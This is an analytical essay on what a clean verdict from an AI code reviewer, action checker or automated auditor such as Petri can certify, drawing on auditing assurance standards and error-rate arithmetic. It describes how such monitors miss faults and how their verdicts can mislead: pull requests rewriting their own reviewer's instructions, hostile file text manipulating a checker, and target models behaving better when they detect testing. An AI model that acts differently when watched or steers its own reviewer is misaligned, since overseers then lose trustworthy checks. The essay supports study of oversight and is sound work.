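# What a clean verdict from an AI reviewer should be allowed to certify

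## AI reviewers, clean verdicts and the ways a verdict can be wrong

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks what a person or another AI has produced or wants to do, and returns findings, an approval or a refusal. The most familiar ones check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that others can look over before anyone merges them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. Some other AI reviewers decide whether an AI agent may run a command, and others probe new AI models for bad behaviour.

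A clean verdict is a reviewer's approval or its report that it found no problem. Clean verdicts are common. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced a reviewer the company also runs on its own code, reports that only 31 percent of pull requests under 50 lines drew findings, so about seven in ten came back clean.

Suppose a developer changes forty lines in the login code of a web service. In the same pull request, she updates an outside library, which means editing the file package.json. She requests a review from Copilot, the AI reviewer on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it posts a general overview with no comments on specific lines. She then notices a small mistake, pushes a fix, and asks the project's owner to merge all the changes.

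The owner now knows that Copilot reviewed the forty lines as they stood at that moment and found nothing worth a comment. He has learned nothing about the library, because GitHub leaves dependency files such as package.json out of Copilot's reviews. The last edit hasn't been reviewed either, because on default settings Copilot reviews a pull request once, and somebody has to ask for a second review. How much the verdict should reassure him about the forty lines depends on how often Copilot catches the faults in login code, which he almost certainly doesn't know. GitHub itself warns that Copilot "is not guaranteed to spot all problems" and advises adding a human review.

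### What the reviewers read and return

According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot reviews code using the changed lines, context such as the pull request's title and description, and any instructions the project has written for it. It can also search the rest of the project's files, but if an organisation has switched off the servers that do this, Copilot gives a more limited review. Its output is a set of comments on particular lines, sometimes with a suggested fix.

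Anthropic's code reviewer runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of bug, then checks the candidate bugs against how the code actually behaves. A review takes 20 minutes on average. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds. Both reviewers can return a clean verdict, but after very different amounts of work.

Copilot takes a project's review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can rewrite the instructions for its own reviewer. GitHub offers this as a convenience for testing new instructions, but an owner who wants to know what a clean verdict covered would have to check whether the pull request changed the instructions.

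Action checkers have the narrower job of approving or denying a specific action. An AI agent that writes software often works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit certain folders. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as reach the network, it traditionally stops and asks a person. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second agent can decide instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this second agent receives a shortened transcript of the session and the exact action awaiting approval, but none of the first agent's hidden reasoning. It returns an approval or a denial, with a rationale. If it approves, the action runs, and a person may never read the verdict.

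Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar checker called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The news site The Decoder reported that, at launch, the classifier was deliberately given no tool results, so that hostile text in a file or web page could not manipulate it. This protection also meant that it had to judge a command without seeing what the agent had just read. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination.

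Automated auditors examine AI models themselves. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Researchers write seed instructions that describe in plain language a situation they want to test. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then acts out each situation with the target model over many turns, simulating the surroundings, and a judge model scores the transcripts on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

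A clean verdict from Petri is a set of low scores for bad behaviour. The auditor has to create the evidence for those scores, whereas a code reviewer is given the code to review. If no seed draws out a particular bad behaviour, the judge has no example of it to score. The target may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this.

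### Silence, "no issues found", approval and "safe"

People tend to run together four outputs that support quite different beliefs.

Silence is the weakest form of clean verdict because so many different events produce it. Nobody may have looked. Of the 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review such work, 61.38 percent had no recorded review activity. The reviewer may also have found something that its settings kept it from reporting. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex flags only the two most serious grades of issue there, so its silence doesn't rule out lesser faults. Or the review may have failed. When Anthropic's code reviewer fails or times out, the title of its entry on the pull request reports this, but the formal result is "neutral", the same as after a completed review. A neutral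 result doesn't block the merge, so someone who checks only whether the merge button works will not notice the failure.

When an action checker raises no objection, it is usually because the action never came up for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox without review. The checker examined the remaining 720, approved 713 and denied 7. OpenAI publishes the share of actions that went ahead, 99.93 percent, as a measure of usability. As a measure of safety, that figure would be close to meaningless, because most of those actions were never inspected and an approval rate doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

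A reviewer can also write a long review that looks diligent but gives the owner no verdict. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied pull requests that changed the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. It classed 39.5 percent of the AI reviews as superficial, meaning that they described the change without judging it.

A reviewer that reports "no issues found" makes a stronger claim, that the review finished and found nothing that met its bar for reporting. Anthropic's code reviewer marks a pull request this way and sometimes adds a short confirming comment. The verdict doesn't state the review's scope. By default, this reviewer looks for bugs that would break a working product and ignores missing tests, so a developer would be wrong to read "no issues" as covering the tests.

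On GitHub, an approval is a form of permission, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. Since September 2026, project administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards that number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. Every Copilot review now also includes an "approval assessment", a judgement on whether the pull request is ready to approve, which does not itself count towards the merge. The assessment and the approval can rest on the same reading of the code, and the approval has more force only because the project's rules let it count.

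A verdict can also be a statement that the work is good or safe. Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, scores each pull request from 0 to 5. Its *Anatomy of a Review* describes the top score as "Production ready" and gives "Merge" as the recommended action. Unlike "no issues found", which describes the search, this score is a claim about the code. Greptile also posts a thumbs-up emoji, which means only that the review has finished, but a hurried owner could mistake it for approval. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes settings under which a clean 5/5 can trigger an actual approval, within a risk limit that the customer chooses.

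So a single review can leave no comments on the code, give it a top score and then serve as the approval that lets it through. Each step is a stronger claim about the code than the last, but the evidence hardly changes. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is one layer of defence.

### Counting the errors

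Even a reviewer that has read everything it should have can flag sound work or pass work that has a problem. Suppose it reviews 1,000 items, of which 100 contain a problem.

| | Flagged | Clean verdict | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a problem | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Sound | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of items that contain a problem before any review, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. The *miss rate* is the share of real problems that the reviewer fails to flag, here 64 of 100, or 64 percent. Researchers more often report *recall*, the share of real problems caught, which is 36 percent here. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 4 of 900, or about 0.4 percent.

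Those last two rates describe the reviewer, and calculating them requires already knowing which items are bad. Someone who has only a verdict needs to know how likely it is to be right. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 36 of 40, or 90 percent. It matters to a developer deciding whether a comment is worth her time. The owner of a pull request with a clean verdict needs the *false omission rate*, the share of items with clean verdicts that contain a problem. In the table, that is 64 of 960, or one in fifteen.

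A tool with these numbers would probably be popular, because nine of its ten comments are right and it almost never flags sound code. Yet it misses nearly two thirds of the problems, and its clean verdict lowers the chance of a problem only from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. The figures are invented, but a catch rate of 36 percent is plausible. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects. Other published results range from under 4 percent of human reviewers' concerns, in the study by Yang and colleagues, to 79.6 percent of bugs that humans caught before merging, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

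High precision puts almost no limit on the miss rate. Suppose a reviewer goes through the same 1,000 items and comments only once, correctly, on the most blatant bug. Its precision is 100 percent, but it misses 99 of the 100 problems. Its 999 clean verdicts have a false omission rate of 9.9 percent, barely below the 10 percent of all items that have problems. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI code-review tools on both measures, notes that "pure precision rewards silence". When Anthropic launched its code reviewer, it reported that engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. That suggests high precision, but the announcement gave no miss rate, and none can be worked out from what it did give.

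Vendors have a decent reason to favour precision, which is that developers stop reading a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall at OpenAI on these grounds, and wrote down the quantity that they want a finding to maximise. In shorter symbols it is:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

The expected value of a review comment is *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *S* is the time a correct finding saves, *V* is the time a person takes to check it, and *F* is the harm a false alarm does, measured in time. Suppose a real bug would take up 100 minutes later, checking a comment takes 20, and a false alarm wastes another 30 through lost trust and distraction. A suspicion with a 30 percent chance of being right then scores 30 − 20 − 21 = −11, so a reviewer that followed the formula would not report it. With these numbers, a comment breaks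 even at a probability of about 38 percent.

This threshold is sensible for the developer because it makes the comments worth reading. But it also makes a clean verdict harder for the owner to interpret. The reviewer may have assigned a 30 percent chance to a serious bug in the login code without reporting it, and the owner would want to know about that.

The claim a clean verdict supports depends on who relies on it, when, and what the reviewer checked. The developer may only want to know whether anything obvious needs fixing before she bothers a colleague, and a quick review with few false alarms is enough for that. The owner is deciding whether to merge, and a company that later runs the service has never seen the review. GitHub cancels a Copilot approval when new edits arrive, so that verdict lasts until the next push. An action checker's approval covers one action, and an audit of an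 AI model covers the version that the auditor tested, in the situations it tried. Accountants who audit company reports had to decide what their conclusions could claim long before AI reviewers existed, and their standards tie the wording of a conclusion to the amount of checking behind it.

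## How auditing standards separate reasonable, limited and negative assurance

In auditing, assurance is the added confidence that an independent examination gives to people who rely on somebody else's information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, sets the general standard for examining things other than past financial results in ISAE 3000 (Revised), *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). It covers subjects as different as a sustainability report and compliance with a law, so its definitions don't depend on company accounts, and most of them make sense for code.

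### What an assurance engagement needs

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The *responsible party* answers for the subject matter, the *practitioner* examines it, and the *intended users* rely on the result to make decisions. The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user. In the login example, the developer is the responsible party, the project's owner is the intended user, and Copilot is in the practitioner's position.

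The practitioner needs *criteria*, the benchmarks for judging the subject. They must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, unbiased, understandable, and reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results. Users must also be able to see them. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. For example, "the login code should be good" would be too vague, but "the service must lock an account after five wrong passwords" could qualify.

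The practitioner then needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. Finally, she states a conclusion in a written report. She may also use a symbol, but only if the written report is readily available alongside it, for instance through a link. By that rule, a thumbs-up emoji or a score of 5/5 on a pull request would need an accompanying report that gives the criteria and the work done.

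### How reasonable and limited assurance differ

The two levels of assurance differ in how far the practitioner reduces *engagement risk*, the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. Engagement risk excludes false alarms, so its counterpart in code review is the risk of giving a clean verdict on code with a fault that would have stopped the owner from merging it.

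In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion to a level that is acceptably low in the circumstances. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the remaining risk is higher but still acceptable. The IAASB sets no percentage for either and notes that assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

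Suppose a bottling company reports how much water it used last year. For limited assurance, the practitioner learns how the company compiles the figure and works out where errors are likely. She might then compare the quarterly totals with the previous year's and ask the site manager about any jump. If his answer fits what she knows about the business, she may not need more evidence.

For reasonable assurance, she would also have to understand the company's internal controls, its own checks on the figure. She would have to do more than ask questions to evaluate their design and confirm that staff had put them into practice. If she planned to rely on them, she would test whether they worked. She might also predict each month's water use from production records, precisely enough to expose a material error, and compare her predictions with the water supplier's invoices.

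If an accountant giving limited assurance finds something that leads her to believe a figure may be materially wrong, she must keep working until she can either conclude that a material error is unlikely or establish that there is one. If she can do neither, she cannot give a clean conclusion.

Materiality depends on what users need, so an error that matters for reasonable assurance matters equally for limited assurance. In AI review, people easily confuse how thoroughly a reviewer searches with which errors it reports. A quick reviewer searches less thoroughly, but a reviewer like Codex on GitHub, which flags only the two most serious grades of issue, has also narrowed what it will report. An owner who thinks of both as "light" reviews will not know which faults the second one was free to leave out.

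Limited assurance also has to be *meaningful*, which the IAASB defines as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". It can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, and where an engagement falls in the range is a matter of judgement. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful to them, and sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough.

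The two invented reviewers from the discussion of error rates show how this might work. The one that commented only once barely changed the chance that code with a clean verdict had a problem, so it would surely fail the test. The other lowered that chance from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, which might be meaningful for a change to a button's colour, but an owner could reasonably consider it too little for login code.

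### Why a limited assurance report must admit to less work

After a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner states her opinion positively, as in the IAASB's example "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." After a limited assurance engagement, she reports that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has materially broken the law. This is called *negative assurance*, or a "negative form of expression" in an earlier version of the standard, reproduced in Masomo Msingi's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*.

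Unlike the positive sentence, which is about the company, the negative sentence is about what came to the practitioner's attention, so someone who had spent ten minutes on the job could write it truthfully. Users learn very little from it unless they also know how thoroughly the practitioner looked, which under ISAE 3000 can vary a great deal from one limited assurance engagement to the next.

For this reason, a limited assurance report must describe the work, usually in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does. It must also state that the procedures were less extensive than for reasonable assurance, and that the assurance is therefore "substantially lower". The practitioner may list procedures she left out. Her summary should not be so short that it is ambiguous, and it should not be "overstated or embellished". Whether readers take in such warnings is an empirical question.

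The newest use of the two levels is in sustainability reporting, where companies disclose information such as their greenhouse gas emissions. The IAASB's standard for checking these disclosures, ISSA 5000, takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, though practitioners may apply it earlier. As of September 2026, IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted it or a local equivalent. They include the United Kingdom, Brazil and Australia, whose version already covers periods from January 2025. China and Japan have so far adopted versions only for voluntary engagements, and the European Commission is still developing its standards for mandatory limited assurance. ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3000 for sustainability work in jurisdictions that use the IAASB's standards, according to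 IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants.

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) still includes the warning that limited assurance involves less work. In one model report, the warning comes in the section directly after the limited assurance conclusion. The same report states that the conclusion doesn't cover the rest of the company's annual report. Copilot excludes package.json from its review, so a similar statement should appear where the owner reads the verdict.

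### When the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion

IAASB staff use "clean" for an unmodified conclusion. A practitioner must modify her conclusion if the information is materially wrong, or if she couldn't get enough evidence and the gap could be material. The form of the modification depends on whether the effects are *pervasive*, which roughly means they spread through the information or undermine users' understanding of it.

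If the effects are material but contained, she gives a *qualified* conclusion, which is clean "except for" the matter she describes. If the information is pervasively wrong, she gives an *adverse* conclusion that it does not meet the criteria. If evidence is missing and the possible effects are pervasive, she issues a *disclaimer*, declining to express any conclusion.

A practitioner may have to issue a disclaimer even when she has found nothing wrong, because she hasn't seen enough evidence to support a clean conclusion. The IAASB describes this situation and forbids her from changing a reasonable assurance engagement to a limited one merely because she couldn't get the evidence for the higher level. By analogy, nobody should relabel an AI review that timed out as a quick review with no findings.

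In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the practitioner gives no overall conclusion. The IAASB explains that the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports what she found. For example, a funding body might ask an accountant to compare 50 invoices with a charity's bank statements. She would report that 49 matched and one didn't, and the funder would draw its own conclusion.

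She could not add that the charity's spending was in order. According to an older standard from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, a practitioner doing this type of work doesn't assess materiality or engagement risk when deciding what evidence to gather, so she cannot tell whether the evidence is enough to support a conclusion. The findings must also be objectively verifiable. In the IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018), this means that different practitioners who carry out the same procedures should get the same results.

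Each of these categories has a rough counterpart among the outputs of AI reviewers:

| Auditing category | What the practitioner claims | Nearest AI reviewer output | What its reader would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In her opinion, the subject meets the criteria | A top score that means "production ready" | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low |
| Limited assurance | Nothing she saw suggests a material problem | "No issues found" | A description of the search and its limits |
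| Agreed-upon procedures | She did these checks and found these facts | A list of named checks with the result of each | A judgement on whether the checks suffice |
| Qualified conclusion | Clean, except for a stated matter | "No issues found", with a note that package.json was out of scope | A separate check of the exception |
| Adverse conclusion | The subject does not meet the criteria | A finding that the change breaks the login | A fix and a new review |
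| Disclaimer | She cannot reach a conclusion | A notice that the review failed or timed out | A completed review |
| No engagement | Nothing | Silence, with no record of a review | A review |

The table has no row for an approval that lets code merge or a command run. Assurance practitioners inform people who then decide, whereas an AI reviewer with approval rights makes part of the decision itself, and an action checker may make all of it.

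### Where the analogy strains

AI reviewers rarely have criteria as firm as a law or a reporting standard. ISAE 3000 mainly concerns engagements in which someone has already measured the subject and, for instance, reported a figure for water use. A developer seldom makes such a definite claim about her code, so the reviewer has to measure the code directly, against whatever its vendor and the project have told it to look for.

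Written review instructions can bring an AI review closer to having proper criteria, especially if the owner chooses them. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to serve a rational purpose when the intended users help select the criteria. But a pull request can rewrite Copilot's instructions, so the party being reviewed can set the criteria, which makes it hard to call them neutral. Proper criteria are easier to set for action checkers, since "block anything that deletes files outside this folder" is a usable rule.

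Independence is a bigger difficulty. The accountants' ethics code, on which ISAE 3000 relies, lists self-review as a threat to a practitioner's objectivity. In one example, the IAASB suggests that no safeguard may be enough if the expert proposed to help a practitioner check information played a significant part in preparing it. An AI model that reviews its own code is in a similar position, and many developers now use the same company's models to write and review code.

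The resemblance is imperfect, because people find it hard to judge their own work partly because they remember their reasons and have a stake in being right. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of writing the code, and OpenAI withholds the first agent's hidden reasoning from its action checker. But both copies share the same training. If the model wrote an unsafe login check because it had learned a mistaken rule about passwords, the reviewing copy has learned the same rule. A reviewer from another developer would probably share fewer such errors, though perhaps still too many, and only testing can establish how often two models miss the same fault.

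Under ISAE 3000, practitioners use professional judgement throughout their work, including to decide what is material, where to look and when they have enough evidence. The IAASB ties this judgement to training and experience, and requires a record that would let an experienced outsider understand the significant judgements. An AI reviewer makes similar choices, and some of them may be good, but a verdict of "no issues found" usually comes without a record of the possible problems the reviewer considered and dismissed.

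With the illustrative numbers used earlier, OpenAI's formula for the value of a review comment would suppress a suspicion that has a 30 percent chance of being a real bug. A practitioner giving limited assurance could hardly ignore a serious suspicion of that strength. She would have to investigate until she resolved it or, if she couldn't, modify her conclusion. A reviewer that silently drops unresolved suspicions below a threshold therefore cannot offer limited assurance, however carefully it reads. Anthropic's code reviewer comes closer, because it checks candidate bugs against the code's behaviour before selecting which ones to report.

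Finally, somebody has to answer for mistakes. The practitioner signs the assurance report and has sole responsibility for its conclusion, even if she relied on an expert. An AI model can't take that responsibility. The vendor could, but GitHub's advice to add a human review suggests that it doesn't intend to.

ISAE 3000's rules on using an expert's work fit this situation better. A practitioner who uses such work must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and decide whether the work is adequate for her purpose. An owner who merges code on behalf of a company could treat the AI reviewer as such an expert and remain answerable for the decision. He would then need evidence of the reviewer's competence, including its miss rate. If the AI's approval is enough to merge the code, nobody fills the practitioner's role unless the company has named someone in advance.

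### Limited assurance or agreed-upon procedures?

A "no issues found" verdict resembles limited assurance in form because, unlike a report on agreed-upon procedures, it gives an overall result in negative terms after the reviewer has chosen where to look. But a limited assurance conclusion also requires someone to have judged that the evidence was sufficient, followed up the warning signs and described the search. A typical AI code review doesn't show the pull request's owner that anyone has done this.

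Most AI reviews therefore use the wording of limited assurance without meeting its conditions. It is safer to read them as agreed-upon procedures, recording that a specific version of a reviewer, with specific settings, read certain files at a certain time and returned the comments listed. The owner can verify these facts and draw his own conclusion. Even this reading is generous, because the owner has probably never agreed to a list of procedures. A second run of the same reviewer might also return different comments, whereas two accountants comparing the same 50 invoices should get the same answer.

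A clean verdict from the better of the two invented reviewers lowers the chance of a problem by an amount that depends on the reviewer's track record and the base rate. A bare record of what the reviewer did doesn't include the size of that drop, but neither do the words "no issues found". An owner who knows the track record and the base rate can calculate the drop. If nobody has measured them, the more confident wording adds no information.

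Human practitioners don't normally publish their miss rates, but they offer training, a firm with quality controls, and a person who signs. An AI reviewer that lacks these needs measured performance in their place, including a published miss rate. If it also had a stated scope and a rule for handling unresolved suspicions, and if a named person accepted responsibility for relying on it, "limited assurance" would be a fair description of its clean verdicts.

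### What AI auditing has borrowed

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of assurance levels to outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. As in accounting, a higher level means more evidence and more confidence in the conclusion.

| Level | Duration and access | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost |
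|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system through its programming interface, plus some internal information | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas outside the sample | $1 million or more |
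| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The example conclusion for AAL-1 is in the negative form: in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". In the AAL-2 example, the auditors state that they reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. This is a positive claim about specific checks, so its form is close to that of a finding from agreed-upon procedures.

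The list of what each level cannot detect is more informative than the accountants' standard warning of "substantially lower" assurance, because an entry such as "any intentional concealment" identifies what the practitioner might have missed. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to carry conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, since a changed filter or a new tool can make a correct conclusion misleading within days. The same idea would help with the developer's last edit to the login code, made after Copilot's review.

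Under ISAE 3000, a limited and a reasonable assurance engagement can cover exactly the same subject, but moving up the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also widens the subject from a single system to the whole company. The top levels guard against active deception, whereas ISAE 3000 normally lets a practitioner accept documents as genuine unless she has reason to doubt them. Independence rules also tighten with each level, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

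In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might not be ready until 2027, and only with heavy investment. The levels describe audits by teams of people. Low scores from an automated auditor such as Petri would not meet even AAL-1, which also involves interviewing key staff and reviewing internal documents.

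Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrowed from the audit opinion instead. Their assessors interview the people around an AI system, from its developers to those it affects, and examine its data, code and models. They grade both the development process and its outcomes at each stage, then give the whole system one of four ratings, here in paraphrase:

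1. The assessors had too little access to evaluate the system.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

The first rating works like a disclaimer and the second like an adverse conclusion. The third and fourth are less like audit opinions because they grade how good the system is, whereas an accountant's clean conclusion means only that the information met the criteria. None of the ratings shows how thorough the assessment was, so the scheme has no equivalent of the distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. The scheme's criteria also come partly from the research team's experience, which makes them less settled than an established reporting standard.

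Kim and colleagues tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool, interviewing four employees, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They also showed the method to six experts. They regard the results as exploratory, and two pilots by the method's designers can't establish that other assessors would give the same ratings.

The first rating is still worth copying because it requires assessors to decide whether they have enough access before they grade anything. Greptile's scale from 0 to 5 has no score for a reviewer that could not see enough to judge, and a missing score is easy to overlook.

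## What a clean result proves in probability

The false omission rate is the chance that the login code still has a problem after a clean review. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives this rate from the base rate *p*, the reviewer's miss rate *m* and its false-alarm rate *f*.

Of all the items reviewed, a share *pm* have both a problem and a clean verdict. The other 1 − *p* are sound, and the reviewer passes all but a share *f* of them, so (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of all items are sound and have a clean verdict. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the false omission rate:

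$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take a miss rate of 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports for Claude Code's action checker. If 10 percent of items contain a problem, *pm* is 0.017 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is 0.8964, so the false omission rate is 0.017 / 0.9134, or about 1.9 percent. At other base rates, the same reviewer's clean verdict means something quite different:

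| Base rate | Chance of a problem after a clean verdict | Problems among 10,000 clean verdicts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | about 0.02% | about 2 |
| 10% | about 1.9% | about 186 |
| 50% | about 14.6% | about 1,458 |

An owner merging a single change might accept a 1.9 percent chance of a problem. But a company that merges 10,000 such changes a year would merge about 186 with problems, roughly one every two days, and the verdicts don't show which ones.

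The reviewer's own contribution is easier to see in odds. A clean verdict from this reviewer divides the odds of a problem by (1 − *f*)/*m*, which is about 5.9, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 10 percent, the odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:53. When problems are rare, most of the confidence that an approved action is safe therefore comes from their rarity. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.98 percent of approved actions were safe, but the figure would be 99.9 percent for a reviewer that approved everything.

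The false-alarm rate has little direct effect on the chance of a problem after a clean verdict, but lowering it usually means missing more problems. Suppose the vendor made the reviewer flag items more readily, so that it missed only 7 percent of problems but wrongly flagged 10 percent of sound items. Developers would hate the false alarms, but at a base rate of 10 percent, the chance of a problem after a clean verdict would drop from 1.9 to about 0.9 percent.

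All these results depend on the miss rate, which Anthropic measured at 17 percent on just 52 dangerous actions. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, the probability that an action is dangerous despite a clean verdict could then be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.2 percent, instead of the single estimate of 1.9 percent.

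### The audit risk model

Accountants plan audits with similar arithmetic. *Audit risk* is engagement risk applied to company accounts: the risk of a clean opinion despite a material error. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US listed companies, traces it to three sources. *Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to material error before any checks. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error, and *detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it too. In its simplest form, the model multiplies them:

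$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. She puts the inherent risk at 50 percent and the control risk at 40 percent, so there is a 20 percent chance that a material error has reached her. She can then allow a detection risk of 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent. If the company's checks were twice as likely to fail, she could allow only 12.5 percent and would have to gather more evidence.

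For the login code, inherent risk is the chance that the developer's first version has a serious fault, and control risk is the chance that the project's automated tests let it through. Detection risk is the AI reviewer's miss rate. If the first two risks are again 50 and 40 percent, a reviewer that misses 17 percent of faults would meet the 5 percent target. The reviewer in the earlier invented example, which missed 64 percent, would leave a risk of 12.8 percent. An owner who can't get a better reviewer could still meet the target by improving the tests until they let through only about 16 percent of faults.

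The miss rate in this calculation must be the reviewer's rate on errors that earlier checks have missed. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, defines the risk at the last step in the same way. Automated tests tend to catch the crude faults, so a reviewer's score on ordinary bugs will probably overstate how well it catches the ones that remain.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often an AI reviewer accepts wrong patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests. They gave three Claude models 90 AI-written patches that had passed the tests for Django, a framework for building websites. Stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Even at the best of nine combinations of model and effort setting, the reviewer accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. They also found that 16.7 percent of all Django patches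 that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stronger ones. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 7.5 percent of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests would be wrong and still be accepted by the reviewer. Of the patches with a clean verdict, about 9 percent would be wrong.

These two figures differ because audit risk is only the *pm* term in the formula for the false omission rate, so it is a share of everything reviewed rather than of the items that came back clean. The gap is small when problems are uncommon. In the auditor's example, an audit risk of 5 percent means that about 5.9 percent of clean opinions are wrong, if she raises no false alarms.

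At the extreme, the model fails as a statement of probability. If inherent risk and control risk are both 100 percent, a detection risk of 5 percent gives an audit risk of 5 percent, and PCAOB includes this case in a worked table. Taken literally, though, those inputs mean that every account contains a material error, so every clean opinion would be wrong. Auditors who enter 100 percent are being cautious rather than stating a belief. PCAOB warns that the model is not a complete mathematical formula, and AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* describes risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. The model is more useful for deciding how much checking to do than for deciding how much to trust a clean opinion.

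### What a record without failures can show

Sometimes the only evidence is a series of trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance of 60 clean trials is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so someone who sees such a run can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 percent.

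The usual 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. For a failure rate *q* and *n* trials, solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of one kind without a death has not ruled out a death rate of 3 percent. Auditors use much the same reasoning when they test a company's controls. In the PCAOB's example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations can support the conclusion that the true deviation rate is no higher than 5 percent.

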